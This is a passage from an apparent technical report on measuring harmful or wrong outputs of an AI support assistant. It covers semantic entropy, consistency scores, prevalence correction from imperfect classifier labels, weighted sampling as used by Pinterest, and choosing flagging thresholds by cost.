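H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 ≈ 0.80 nats.

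The entropy of ten answers ranges from 0, when they all have the same meaning, to ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, when each has a different meaning. It is therefore 0 even if all ten answers tell the customer with the swollen power bank to open it.

This version counts the answers in each group. The full version weights each group by the probabilities the model gave to the words in its answers, but some commercial services don't reveal those probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues found that counting works about as well.

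Semantic entropy is calculated for the question, so the reset question scores 0.80 whether the customer was told ten seconds or one minute. *The First Token Knows* (Gabriel and Wang, 2026) tests a related score, the share of sampled answers that agree with the main one. This would be 0.7 for "ten seconds" and 0.1 for "one minute", which seems more useful if the company has to decide which customers to call.

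Longer replies take more work to score because they contain several claims. When Farquhar and colleagues tested biographies written by GPT-4, their software split each biography into factual claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to every question. A support reply with five claims would need at least 15 extra answers.

Even without splitting replies, generating ten extra answers for each would mean 10 million extra answers a day. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) presents a method that needs 41% fewer answers on average for the same performance, but the company would still have to generate about 6 million a day.

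The company could instead rerun only the prompts behind its 1,899 daily flags, ten times each, which would take 18,990 extra answers. This would help staff understand the harmful replies that the classifier catches, but it wouldn't find any of the 100 that it misses. If the assistant recommends opening the power bank in all ten runs, everyone who asks that question is probably getting the same dangerous advice. If it does so in only one run, most of them are getting a safe answer.

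### SelfCheckGPT and scores that need only one answer

SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) also samples several answers, but it checks whether they support or contradict the answer the user received, rather than grouping them (Li, Fang and colleagues, *OpenHalDet*, 2026). It can check each sentence of that answer separately. One version uses a natural language inference model and averages the probability that each sampled answer contradicts the sentence. Other versions compare words or embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text).

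Suppose the assistant tells a customer that her headphones charge in two hours and are waterproof. If five other answers all mention two hours but four of them say the headphones aren't waterproof, the first claim gets a low inconsistency score and the second a high one. A reviewer then knows to check the waterproof claim in the manual.

First-token confidence costs much less because it uses only the answer that the model has already given. Before a language model writes each token, it calculates a probability for every possible one. If a customer asks whether she can open a swollen power bank, the first token may be "Yes" or "No", which already settles the matter. Gabriel and Wang take the 100 most probable first tokens, rescale their probabilities to add up to one, and calculate

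confidence = 1 − H ÷ log 100,

where H is the entropy of those probabilities. The result is 1 if one token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely. It is easy to misread the values in between. A model that gives "No" 90% and "Yes" 10% gets a confidence of 0.93, and one that is evenly split between the two still gets 0.85.

Gabriel and Wang tested the score on two sets of factual questions with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Its average AUROC was 0.820, compared with 0.793 for agreement in meaning among ten sampled answers, and it required about one-eleventh as much computation for generating text. The advantage was statistically significant in only three of the six combinations of model and question set, so Gabriel and Wang describe the two scores as roughly equal. Combining them raised the AUROC by only 0.021 on average, which suggests that they mostly measure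 the same uncertainty.

These questions had short answers, such as a name. A support reply that starts with "Thanks for getting in touch" would probably have high first-token confidence whatever came next. Gabriel and Wang's method skips punctuation and fixed prefixes such as "Answer:", so the company would have to extend it to skip greetings too. The method also needs the token probabilities.

*Semantic Entropy Probes* instead trains a small model to predict semantic entropy from the language model's internal activity as it produces a single answer. This requires access to the language model's internals. In Li and colleagues' tests on question answering, these probes did better than semantic entropy with Llama 3.1 8B (an AUROC of 0.81 against 0.63), but no better with the smaller Llama 3.2 3B (0.66 for both). Perhaps the larger model's internal activity contains information about correctness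 that a handful of sampled answers doesn't reveal.

### How often consistent answers are right

Answers that a model repeats are right more often than answers that it changes, but many of them are still wrong. Joo, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, asked an old GPT-3 model 1,000 questions that require combining several facts. They then asked again with a phrase such as "It must be" at the start of the answer. With that phrase, the model repeated 83% of its right answers and 33% of its wrong ones. It had answered only 346 questions correctly to begin with, so the counts come to roughly this:

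| First answer | Same answer again | Different answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 286 | 60 | 346 |
| Wrong | 215 | 439 | 654 |
| Total | 501 | 499 | 1,000 |

Consistency raised the chance that an answer was right from 35% to 57%, which isn't enough to rely on. Inconsistency was a much clearer sign that an answer was wrong in this test, because 88% of the changed answers were wrong.

Inconsistency would also be a poor indicator of harmful replies in the support assistant's traffic. If harmful replies changed as often as the wrong answers did, and acceptable replies as often as the right ones, the company would flag about 670 harmful replies a day along with 172,000 acceptable ones, so fewer than one flag in 200 would be correct. Current models may be more or less consistent than GPT-3 was, but any consistency score will have this problem unless acceptable replies almost never vary.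 A company could still use such a score to decide which replies to pass to a slower, more accurate check.

Other studies report how well agreement in meaning separates wrong answers from right ones.

| Study | What the models did | Model size (parameters) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar and colleagues | Short factual answers and maths problems | 7 to 70 billion | 0.79 |
| Gabriel and Wang | Short factual answers | 7 to 8 billion | 0.79 |
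| Li and colleagues | Eight kinds of task, from summaries to code | 3 to 14 billion | 0.51 to 0.76 |
| Bera and colleagues | Seven sets of questions | 7 billion | 0.60 |
| Cherif | Three sets of questions | 1.5 to 3 billion | 0.53 |

These figures are all for semantic entropy, except that Gabriel and Wang measured the share of answers that agree with the main one. Farquhar and colleagues averaged over 30 combinations of task and model, and found similar results across three model families. SelfCheckGPT's results vary similarly. Its AUROC was 0.58 in Bera and colleagues' tests, while one version reached 0.81 on maths problems with Llama 3.1 8B in Li and colleagues' tests.

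### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when they asked a model for the target of the drug sotorasib, it sometimes gave the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. They explicitly exclude errors learned from false training data, lies in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning.

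Semantic entropy is also practical because it needs neither correct answers for comparison nor labelled examples of errors, so it can work on new kinds of questions. In the researchers' tests, a method trained on labelled examples got worse when the questions differed from its training data. The researchers consider 0.79 a lower bound for how well semantic entropy detects confabulations, because the tests also counted errors it wasn't designed to find.

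A score's AUROC depends on the mix of errors because it is an average over all wrong answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a score has an AUROC of 0.90 for arbitrary errors and 0.50 for errors that the model repeats every time. Its overall AUROC is 0.80 if three-quarters of the errors are arbitrary, but 0.60 if only a quarter are. The same score could therefore produce a result like Farquhar and colleagues' or one like Bera and colleagues'.

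Bera and colleagues found repeated errors when they tested Mistral 7B on SQuAD 2.0, one of their question sets. Many of its questions have no answer, and the model consistently made up an answer instead of saying there was none. Even their full method, which combines semantic entropy with many other signals, had an AUROC of only 0.56 on this set.

Chakrabarti (2026) tested a related weakness, called detector blindness, in *Reliability Scales Inversely*. A model that invents a fact early in a long answer tends to build on it. For example, the support assistant might wrongly say that a power bank has a removable battery and then give confident instructions for removing it. In the test, four Qwen3 models wrote long factual answers, and a Claude model with web search checked every claim. Chakrabarti then compared the first claim in each run of consecutive unsupported claims with the rest of that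 run.

| Model size (parameters) | Mean semantic entropy, first claim | Mean semantic entropy, following claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.365 | 0.264 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.296 | 0.204 |
| 4 billion | 0.306 | 0.203 |
| 8 billion | 0.255 | 0.167 |

The following claims had 28% to 34% lower entropy, although there were nearly four times as many (10,900 compared with 2,858). Chakrabarti's explanation is that the model's uncertainty about its next word falls almost immediately after it invents something, because the text reads smoothly again. Its disagreement with a stronger model lasts several tokens longer.

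"Blindness" seems too strong a word for a drop of about a third. The test compares unsupported claims only with each other, so it doesn't show how many would look just like correct claims. It also concerns later errors within one answer, which is different from giving the same wrong answer every time someone asks. The result is at most indirect evidence about the power bank question.

The support company could find out which type of error it has by taking the prompts that led to harmful replies in its gold set, running each one ten times, and counting how often the assistant repeats the harmful advice. If it nearly always does, sampling more answers would waste money, and the company should compare replies with the manual instead.

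### Other reasons the results differ

Bera and colleagues trained a classifier on 31 signals, including semantic entropy. They report an AUROC of 0.81 for all seven question sets together, but it ranged from 0.54 to 0.75 when they tested each set separately. They report 0.60 for semantic entropy alone and conclude that no single signal is enough.

The pooled figure is probably higher because the sets differ in difficulty. The model got 27% of the answers wrong in the easiest set and 85% in the hardest. Given the listed size and error rate of each set, a score based only on which set a question came from would reach an AUROC of about 0.78. Bera and colleagues rescaled their signals within each set, which removes some, but perhaps not all, of the information about which set a question came from. The support company would have the same problem if it tested a score on easy billing questions and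 difficult repair questions together, so it should measure the AUROC for each topic separately.

How researchers judge correctness also affects the result. Bera and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its embedding was similar enough to that of a reference answer, a method they acknowledge is noisy. Gabriel and Wang had a language model compare each answer with a list of accepted ones. Both teams tested versions of Mistral 7B on the TriviaQA question set. Bera and colleagues' full set of signals had an AUROC of 0.65, while Gabriel and Wang got 0.72 from agreement in meaning alone. The comparison isn't exact because the model versions and question samples differed, but noisy labels would explain at least part of the gap.

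*Self-Attention as Transport* (Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura, 2026) cites earlier work in which answer length affected both the detectors' scores and the automatic labels of correctness, which distorted the rankings of detectors. In some standard tests, simple length-based rules did as well as complex detectors. The company should therefore check whether a score still works among replies of similar length.

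The same score can also work better for some models and tasks than for others. In Li and colleagues' tests with Llama 3.2 3B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.76 on multilingual multiple-choice questions and 0.52 on maths problems. They sampled only five answers per question. If the score is based on counting the answers in each group, five answers allow only seven combinations of group sizes, from all the same to all different, so many questions get the same score.

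Cherif found that semantic entropy for four small models was higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, the opposite of what it should be. After he reversed the scores, the AUROC was 0.53. His tests covered 600 answers, and in one of the three question sets only five answers were wrong, so the exact figures are uncertain. But Bera and colleagues' results include a similar case, in which a measure of how widely answers spread across groups had an AUROC of 0.28 by itself. They list it among the weak signals, although reversing it would give 0.72, which is better than semantic entropy.

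Software can calculate consistency scores without correct answers, but a company still needs some labelled replies to find out whether a high score indicates a problem in its own traffic.

### When different answers are all acceptable

Semantic entropy can also be high when nothing is wrong. If a customer asks how to make her phone battery last longer, ten runs might produce ten different tips, such as lowering the screen brightness or keeping the phone out of the sun, none of which entails another. The entropy is then 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten runs, although every tip is good. The power bank question, which got the same dangerous answer ten times, scores 0, the minimum. A reviewer who read the replies from the highest score down would see the harmless battery tips before the dangerous advice.

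The grouping can also be too strict. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave the full date, 1 October 1998, and others gave only the year. The software put them in separate groups and treated the model as uncertain, even though the difference probably didn't matter to anyone asking. But a customer who asks when her warranty expires needs the day as well as the year.

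A score that counts contradictions would handle the battery tips better, because advice to lower the brightness doesn't contradict advice to avoid heat. The version of SelfCheckGPT that uses a natural language inference model works this way. But if the assistant invents a different product feature each time, the answers may not contradict one another either, and all the inventions would pass.

The company could also use a classifier to limit the score to questions that should have one answer, such as how long to hold a button or whether a device is waterproof. This would greatly reduce the number of extra answers too, but the assistant may give some of its harmful advice in reply to open questions, which the score would then miss.

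### Measuring the consistency of agents

Two runs of an agent can differ in their actions as well as their final answers. Rabanser and colleagues measure three kinds of consistency for agents and report them separately from accuracy.

Outcome consistency shows whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. For each task, they calculate (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs, and then average over all tasks. With five runs per task, the values are:

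| Successful runs out of five | Accuracy | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.36 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.04 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.04 |
| 1 | 20% | 0.36 |
| 0 | 0% | 1.00 |

An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent by this measure, so the score is informative about quality only alongside accuracy. Also, with only five runs, an agent that succeeded at random half the time would score 0.2 on average, although its true consistency is 0.

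Trajectory consistency compares the actions that an agent takes in different runs. One version compares how often each type of action occurs, and another compares their order. Suppose a refund agent looks up the order, checks the customer's identity and issues the refund. In a second run, it issues the refund before checking the identity. Both runs contain the same actions, so the first version gives a consistency of 1. The second version counts the steps that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one sequence into the other. Here that takes two changes in a sequence of three, so the consistency is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33. The company would want to know about this difference even if both customers were entitled to their refunds.

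Resource consistency measures how much the cost, time or number of calls varies between runs. If the standard deviation is 30% of the mean, the score is e to the power of −0.3, or 0.74.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One test set contained 165 tasks for general assistants. The other simulated airline customer service, and the team used only the 26 of its 50 tasks that earlier researchers had found free of errors. Each agent attempted every task five times, with the temperature at zero where the model allowed it.

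Outcome consistency was low for all the models, including the most recent ones. Agents chose similar types of actions from run to run but varied more in the order they took them. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this may be because larger models have more ways to solve a task. They also combined consistency with other measures, such as how well agents handle reworded instructions, into an overall reliability score. This score improved only slightly over the two years, while accuracy rose much more. The study used only two test sets and one agent setup for each, so the results may not apply to every product.

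Unlike semantic entropy, outcome consistency requires someone to judge whether each run succeeded. Software can calculate trajectory and resource consistency from the logs alone. But all three measures require repeated runs of the same task, and a company can't issue a real customer's refund five times to see whether the agent does it the same way. It would have to replay the request in a copy of its systems where no money moves.

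## Estimating how common a problem is from imperfect labels

In the invented example, the classifier flags 1,899 of the support assistant's 1,000,000 daily replies, or 0.19%, but only 0.1% of the replies are harmful. If the company reported this flag rate as its rate of harmful advice, it would report nearly twice the true rate, because the classifier wrongly flags 999 harmless replies and misses only 100 harmful ones. The company can instead correct the flag rate for the classifier's errors, or have people read a sample of replies and count the harmful ones. Both methods need human labels, and the correction needs surprisingly many when the problem is this rare.

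### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Flags come from harmful replies that the classifier catches and from acceptable replies that it wrongly flags, so

measured rate = recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence).

For the support assistant, this is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.001 × 0.999 = 0.001899. The company can see the measured rate and wants to know the prevalence. Rearranging gives

prevalence = (measured rate − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate),

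which is (0.001899 − 0.001) ÷ (0.9 − 0.001) = 0.001, or the true 0.1%.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for disease screening in 1978. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues review how epidemiologists use it in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (2026), and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for LLM judges. The denominator, recall minus the false positive rate, is also called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that flags harmful and acceptable replies at the same rate. When it is 0, the flag rate is the same at any prevalence, so the formula cannot estimate prevalence.

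When a problem is common, the correction may hardly change the estimate. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used a classifier to look for security vulnerabilities in skills, which are add-on packages for AI agents. The classifier flagged 26.1% of the skills. On 200 skills with known answers, it had a recall of 82.5% and a false positive rate of 5.8%. Correcting for these errors raised the estimate only to 26.5%.

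That false positive rate is 58 times the support classifier's, but the misses and false flags almost cancel. According to Dobi and colleagues, they cancel exactly when the prevalence equals the false positive rate divided by the sum of the miss rate and the false positive rate. That prevalence is about 25% for the skills classifier and 1% for the support classifier. At lower prevalences, the flag rate overestimates how common the problem is, and the error grows quickly. If only 0.1% of skills were vulnerable, the skills classifier would still flag 5.9% of all skills.

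### A small error in the false positive rate

The correction needs accurate error rates. Suppose the support classifier's true false positive rate is 0.12%, but the company assumes 0.10%. The classifier then flags about 2,099 replies a day, and the formula gives (0.002099 − 0.001) ÷ 0.899 = 0.122%, which is 22% too high. A mistake about recall affects the estimate less. If the true recall were 80% and the company assumed 90%, the estimate would be only 11% too low, even though that mistake is 500 times as large in percentage points.

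If the company estimates the false positive rate from 1,000 acceptable replies and already knows the recall, these are the possible results:

| False flags among 1,000 acceptable replies | Chance of this result | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.21% |
| 1 | 37% | 0.10% |
| 2 | 18% | −0.01% |
| 3 or more | 8% | −0.12% or lower |

The estimate is about twice the true value more than a third of the time and negative about a quarter of the time. Negative estimates are a known problem in medicine too. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, say that the correction often produces them and criticise the habit of treating a test's error rates as known exactly.

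Edwards and colleagues apply the correction to a survey in East Africa, in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the result is compatible with a prevalence anywhere from zero to almost 10%. The estimate is this uncertain mainly because the false positive rate came from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. The corrected figure would have been 5.7% if none of the 32 had tested positive, and about −1% if two had.

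To pin down a false positive rate of 0.1% to within 0.02 percentage points, with 95% confidence, the support company would have to review 1.96² × 0.001 × 0.999 ÷ 0.0002², or about 96,000, acceptable replies. Even then it would know the prevalence only roughly. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use this formula for the variance of the corrected estimate:

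variance = [m(1 − m) ÷ n + (1 − p)² f(1 − f) ÷ a + p² r(1 − r) ÷ h] ÷ (r − f)²

Here *m* is the measured rate among *n* replies, *p* is the corrected prevalence, *f* is the false positive rate estimated from *a* acceptable replies, and *r* is the recall estimated from *h* harmful ones. With a day's traffic, 96,000 acceptable replies and 200 harmful ones, the 95% interval for *p* runs from about 0.075% to 0.125%. Uncertainty about the false positive rate accounts for 82% of the variance, and uncertainty about recall accounts for less than 4%. Dobi and colleagues therefore choose how many items people should check based mainly on how many acceptable ones they need.

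*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that Rogan and Gladen's own interval performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation. Lee and colleagues use a later version that adds one imaginary correct label and one imaginary wrong label to each reviewed group, so that zero false flags in 1,000 replies counts as a rate of about 0.1% rather than zero. When they tried it on people's votes between pairs of chatbots, the 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide on average.

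### Error rates from the wrong replies

A large review doesn't help if the classifier makes different errors on the reviewed replies than on the replies the company wants to measure. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had LLM judges mark answers to biology questions from two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but according to the raw labels of one judge, Mistral Large, it was 12.7 points less accurate. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates made the estimate worse, putting Gemma 33 points behind with a 95% interval that excluded zero.

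The judge was much better at marking Qwen's answers (a J of 0.38) than Gemma's (0.09). When J is small, the correction divides by a small number, which magnifies any mismatch. The support classifier has little of this problem because its J is 0.899, but low prevalence still makes it vulnerable. Suppose a new version of the assistant writes more safety warnings, which raise the false positive rate from 0.10% to 0.12%. If the company kept using the old error rates, its estimate of harmful advice would rise by 22% even though the true rate had not changed. It should estimate the error rates again on replies from the new version.

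Lee and colleagues are more optimistic about reusing error rates. They show that the correction stays accurate when the share of problem cases differs between the reviewed set and the traffic, provided that the classifier's error rates are the same in both. That condition does not always hold, and it fails in Fiedler's biology test. A gold set in which half the cases are harmful can therefore give a usable estimate of recall, but the false positive rate still has to be estimated from ordinary traffic.

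### Counting directly

If people are going to read 96,000 replies, they could draw them at random and count the harmful ones. They would find about 96, which gives the prevalence to within 0.02 percentage points. This is slightly more precise than the corrected estimate and doesn't require the classifier.

Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected LLM judge gives a more precise estimate than directly counting the same number of human labels. The judge's advantage is greatest when about half the cases are positive, and it shrinks as the problem gets rarer. None of the seven judges they tested on the chatbot votes was accurate enough to beat direct counting, although GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier test set. Their condition also fails for the support assistant, so the correction would need about 35% more human labels than direct counting for the same precision.

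A method called prediction-powered inference uses the human labels and the classifier together. Fiedler tests a version called PPI++, which in the support example would be

estimate = harmful share in the human sample + λ × (flag rate in all traffic − flag rate in the sample).

The method adjusts for a sample that is unrepresentative by chance. Suppose people read 10,000 random replies and find 12 harmful ones (0.12%), and the classifier flags 23 of the same replies (0.23%). The classifier flags only 0.19% of all traffic, so the sample probably contains too many suspicious replies. The best λ here is about 0.47, which lowers the estimate to 0.12% + 0.47 × (0.19% − 0.23%), or about 0.10%. If the classifier is useless, the best λ is 0 and the estimate is simply the rate people found in the sample.

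In the support example, this would cut the number of human labels by about 43%. It also doesn't require old error rates to still hold, because the labels come from the traffic the company is measuring. A bad judge can still distort the estimate. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

### The replies that the classifier did not flag

Nearly half of the flagged replies are harmful. If the company read only flagged replies, it would find the 900 harmful ones that the classifier catches but miss the other 100.

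*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which counts mentions of pregnancy in police crash reports, warns that when prevalence is near one in a thousand, the corrected count is meaningless unless the false positive rate is almost zero. So it applies the correction only within a preselected group of reports, where cases are about a thousand times more common. This stabilizes the correction, but somebody still has to check the excluded reports for missed cases.

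*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports an extreme case from an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The automatic check meant to catch the agent's failures flagged nothing in 100 test conversations, so the measured rate was zero, but human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. With a measured rate of zero, the correction gives a prevalence of zero or less, whatever the recall.

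The check's LLM judge had often detected the problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it noted a suspected bug in 125, but none of these notes led to a flag because the final check responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules. This is a company's small study of its own product, using generated conversations that deliberately included many difficult orders, so the rates may not apply elsewhere. However, the formula cannot correct the results of any classifier that never flags anything.

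The support company's 100 missed replies are among 998,101 unflagged ones, or about one in 10,000. If staff read 10,000 unflagged replies at random, they would find one miss on average and have a 37% chance of finding none. If they found none, there could still be up to about 300 misses a day, at 95% confidence.

Even so, this is a much better use of people's time than reading replies at random from all traffic. Suppose the company reads all 1,899 flagged replies and 10,000 of the rest. The first group gives an exact count of 900. Each harmful reply in the second group stands for about 100 in the traffic, so the total comes to 900, 1,000, 1,100 or occasionally more. This gives roughly the precision of a random sample of 96,000. The following figures are calculations for the invented example, for an estimate within about 0.02 percentage points of the true prevalence:

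| Method | Replies that people read |
|---|---|
| Correct the flag rate with error rates from a random sample | 129,000 |
| Count the harmful replies in a random sample | 96,000 |
| Combine the two with PPI++ | 55,000 |
| Read every flagged reply and a random sample of the rest | 12,000 |

The last method depends heavily on a few judgments about unflagged replies. If reviewers mislabelled one in every 10,000 acceptable replies as harmful, they would double the apparent number of misses, so a second person should check every unflagged reply they label harmful. Reviewers also overlook real defects. When two people independently labelled 80 of Zhang and colleagues' conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in nine, with eight in common. In seven of their eight disagreements, one reviewer had missed a real defect. A human count is therefore more likely to be too low than too high,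 at least for defects that take careful reading to notice.

### Sampling by risk score

The company can improve the estimate further by using the classifier's scores as well as its flags. Suppose half of the 100 missed replies are among the 8,101 unflagged replies with the most suspicious scores. Instead of drawing all 10,000 replies at random, staff read 2,000 from this group and 8,000 from the remaining 990,000. Each harmful reply found in the first group counts as about four, because staff read about a quarter of that group, and each one found in the second counts as about 124. This weighting keeps the estimate correct on average even though suspicious replies are overrepresented in the sample. The margin of error falls from about 196 harmful replies a day to 157. Random sampling would need over 50% more reading to achieve the same reduction.

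Dividing replies into groups like this is called stratified sampling. Importance sampling instead gives each reply its own chance of selection, which rises with its score, and weights each selected reply in inverse proportion to that chance. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro compared these methods and a combination of them on six datasets in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026). They estimated how often a classifier was wrong, which poses the same sampling problem as estimating how often a reply is harmful.

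The dataset closest to the support assistant's traffic was a proprietary one with 342,035 items and an error rate of 0.44%. With 500 labels, stratified sampling was 2.6 times as efficient as random sampling, importance sampling 4.2 times and the combination 6.3 times. Random sampling would therefore need about 6.3 times as many labels as the combination for the same expected squared error. With 2,500 labels, the combination was 4.5 times as efficient as random sampling and importance sampling alone was 4.9 times as efficient, a difference well within the margin of error.

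Importance sampling may not help when the scores rank the items badly. On a small breast cancer dataset, its efficiency was 0.92, so it was no better than random sampling and possibly a little worse. Adding strata raised the efficiency to 1.65.

Large weights are the main danger. If a harmful reply has a very low score, the sample will usually miss it, and the estimate will be too low. On the rare occasion that the sample includes it, its large weight can push the estimate far too high. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports both errors. It estimates how often fine-tuned models fail by sampling under conditions that make failures more common, then reweighting. The estimates went wrong where that sampling covered few of the kinds of failure that occur in normal use. Direct sampling, which needs no weights, wasn't a good alternative, because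 with the same number of labels it found no failures for most of the rates being estimated.

### How Pinterest measures prevalence

Pinterest has used weighted sampling every day for over a year to estimate the prevalence of content that breaks its rules. Dobi and colleagues, who built the system, define prevalence as the share of views that went to such content. A violating post with 10,000 views therefore counts 10,000 times as much as one with one view, and a violating post that nobody saw doesn't count.

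Each post viewed that day gets a sampling weight equal to its number of views multiplied by a risk score from Pinterest's existing safety models. A post without a score gets a typical one, such as the day's median. The software also adds a tiny constant to every score so that no post has a zero chance of selection. It then gives each post a random number between 0 and 1, divides the negative logarithm of that number by the post's weight, and keeps the posts with the smallest results, which tend to be those with large weights. The software can do this as it reads the data, holding only the current sample in memory.

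The estimate then undoes the weighting. Suppose two posts have 1,000 views each and risk scores of 0.5 and 0.01. The first is about 50 times as likely to enter the sample, but if both do, the second counts 50 times as much. The risk score affects which posts go to Pinterest's LLM judge, but not how the judge labels them.

In the typical setups that Dobi and colleagues describe, daily samples range from 10,000 to 100,000 posts per policy area. The software also stores where each sampled post's views came from, so one sample can provide separate estimates for different countries or parts of the site. Prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, which suggests that counting complaints would have given different results.

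In production, weighting by risk score rather than by views alone multiplied the share of violating posts in the sample by 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas. More violations per label usually make the estimate more precise, but precision can improve by less than these factors suggest, or not at all. Dobi and colleagues show this in a simulation with 10,000 labels, in which they raised the risk score to different powers. A higher power concentrates the sample more on suspicious posts.

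| Power of the risk score | Violating share of the sample | Width of the 95% interval, relative to power 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (views only) | 0.5% | about 1.9 |
| 1 (Pinterest's choice) | 1.9% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 20% | 2.9 |

With a power of 4, the sample contained 40 times as many violations as one drawn without a risk score, but the estimate was less precise because a few posts with very large weights dominated it. The 10,000 labels gave about the same precision as 100 equally weighted ones. Pinterest therefore monitors this effective sample size as well as the number of violations it finds.

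The simulation also tested worse risk scores, such as those from an out-of-date safety model. The reweighted estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, but the intervals became 27% wider with moderately worse scores and 63% wider with much worse ones. Staying accurate on average is a major advantage for monitoring over the Rogan-Gladen correction, whose estimates shift when its false positive rate is out of date.

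### When Pinterest applies the correction

The language model can still mislabel posts in a good sample. Pinterest has people check posts from the same weighted sample to estimate the model's recall and false positive rate. Posts chosen for convenience could give the wrong rates if, for example, the model makes more mistakes on posts that many people see.

Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate, partly to keep the metric simple. It applies the Rogan-Gladen correction when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between the model's labels and people's labels gets close to the smallest change that its weekly alert should detect. The first condition is a rule of thumb, and it makes sense because the correction adds enough noise that it can do more harm than good when false positives are a small part of the total.

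By this rule, the support company should correct its figure, because its false positive rate of 0.1% is well above 0.019%, a tenth of its measured rate. The uncorrected rate would also understate changes. If the true prevalence doubled, the flag rate would rise by only 47%, because the false flags would stay almost the same.

All of Pinterest's production results come from its own staff and are given only in relative terms. The company keeps the prevalence confidential and reports the language model's false positive rate only as a difference from a human reviewer's. Outsiders can rerun the simulation but can't tell how many of the violations Pinterest counts are real, so the evidence for the sampling method is stronger than the evidence for the labels.

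### From posts to AI replies

Pinterest applies its method to content that users post, but most of the method would also work for the support assistant's output. The trained classifier could supply the risk scores, an LLM judge could label a daily sample, and people could check part of that sample. The judge would need a very low false positive rate, or the original problem would recur in the unflagged part of the sample.

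The number of views is less useful for support replies because normally only one customer reads each reply, whereas one label on a post can cover thousands of views. The company would have to weight by risk alone and would probably need more labels for the same precision. It could recover some of the advantage by grouping identical replies, such as standard instructions for resetting a router, and labelling each group once. Replies that are only similar should stay separate, since a missing "don't" can turn safe advice about a battery into dangerous advice.

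## Choosing the threshold at which an output is flagged

The support classifier's 90% recall and 0.1% false positive rate both depend on where the company sets the threshold. A lower threshold would raise both. The company can choose the threshold by comparing the consequences of missed bad replies and false alarms (acceptable replies that are flagged), by estimating how many flagged replies its staff can read, or by setting a limit on false alarms.

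### Choosing by cost

In this invented example, a review costs $2 in staff time, and a harmful reply that nobody catches costs an average of $500 in refunds and claims. If a reply has probability *p* of being harmful, leaving it unreviewed costs 500 × *p* dollars on average. Reviewing it is worthwhile when that exceeds $2, so the company should flag every reply with a probability of being harmful above 2 ÷ 500, or 0.4%.

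*Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) derives the same ratio, review cost divided by miss cost, assuming reviewers make no mistakes. If the support staff overlooked one harmful reply in five, a review would be worth less, so the threshold would rise to 2 ÷ (0.8 × 500), or 0.5%.

A threshold of 0.4% would probably mean many more flags than the company has now. If half of the 100 missed harmful replies are among the 8,101 unflagged replies with the most suspicious scores, as in the sampling example, then on average 0.62% of that group is harmful. Reading the whole group would cost $16,202 a day and save $25,000. The company should therefore lower its threshold to include most or all of it, even though flags would rise from 1,899 to about 10,000 and precision would fall from 47% to 9.5%. The remaining 990,000 replies aren't worth reading, because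 each review would save only about 2.5 cents.

A company can also account for how serious each kind of error is without using probabilities, by trying many thresholds on labelled examples and adding up the weighted errors at each. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach at Google DeepMind. The probes are small classifiers that take a language model's internal activity as input, here to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The chosen threshold has the lowest weighted average of error rates, with weights of 5 for missed attacks, 2 for false flags on harmless cybersecurity questions, and 50 for false flags on ordinary requests.

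Giving false flags on ordinary outputs ten times the weight of missed attacks can be reasonable, because the weights apply to rates and attacks are rare. At the support company, for example, raising the false positive rate by one percentage point adds 9,990 reviews a day, which cost $19,980. Losing one percentage point of recall means missing ten more harmful replies a day, which cost $5,000. The false positive rate therefore deserves about four times the weight of the miss rate, even though a single miss costs 250 times as much as a single review.

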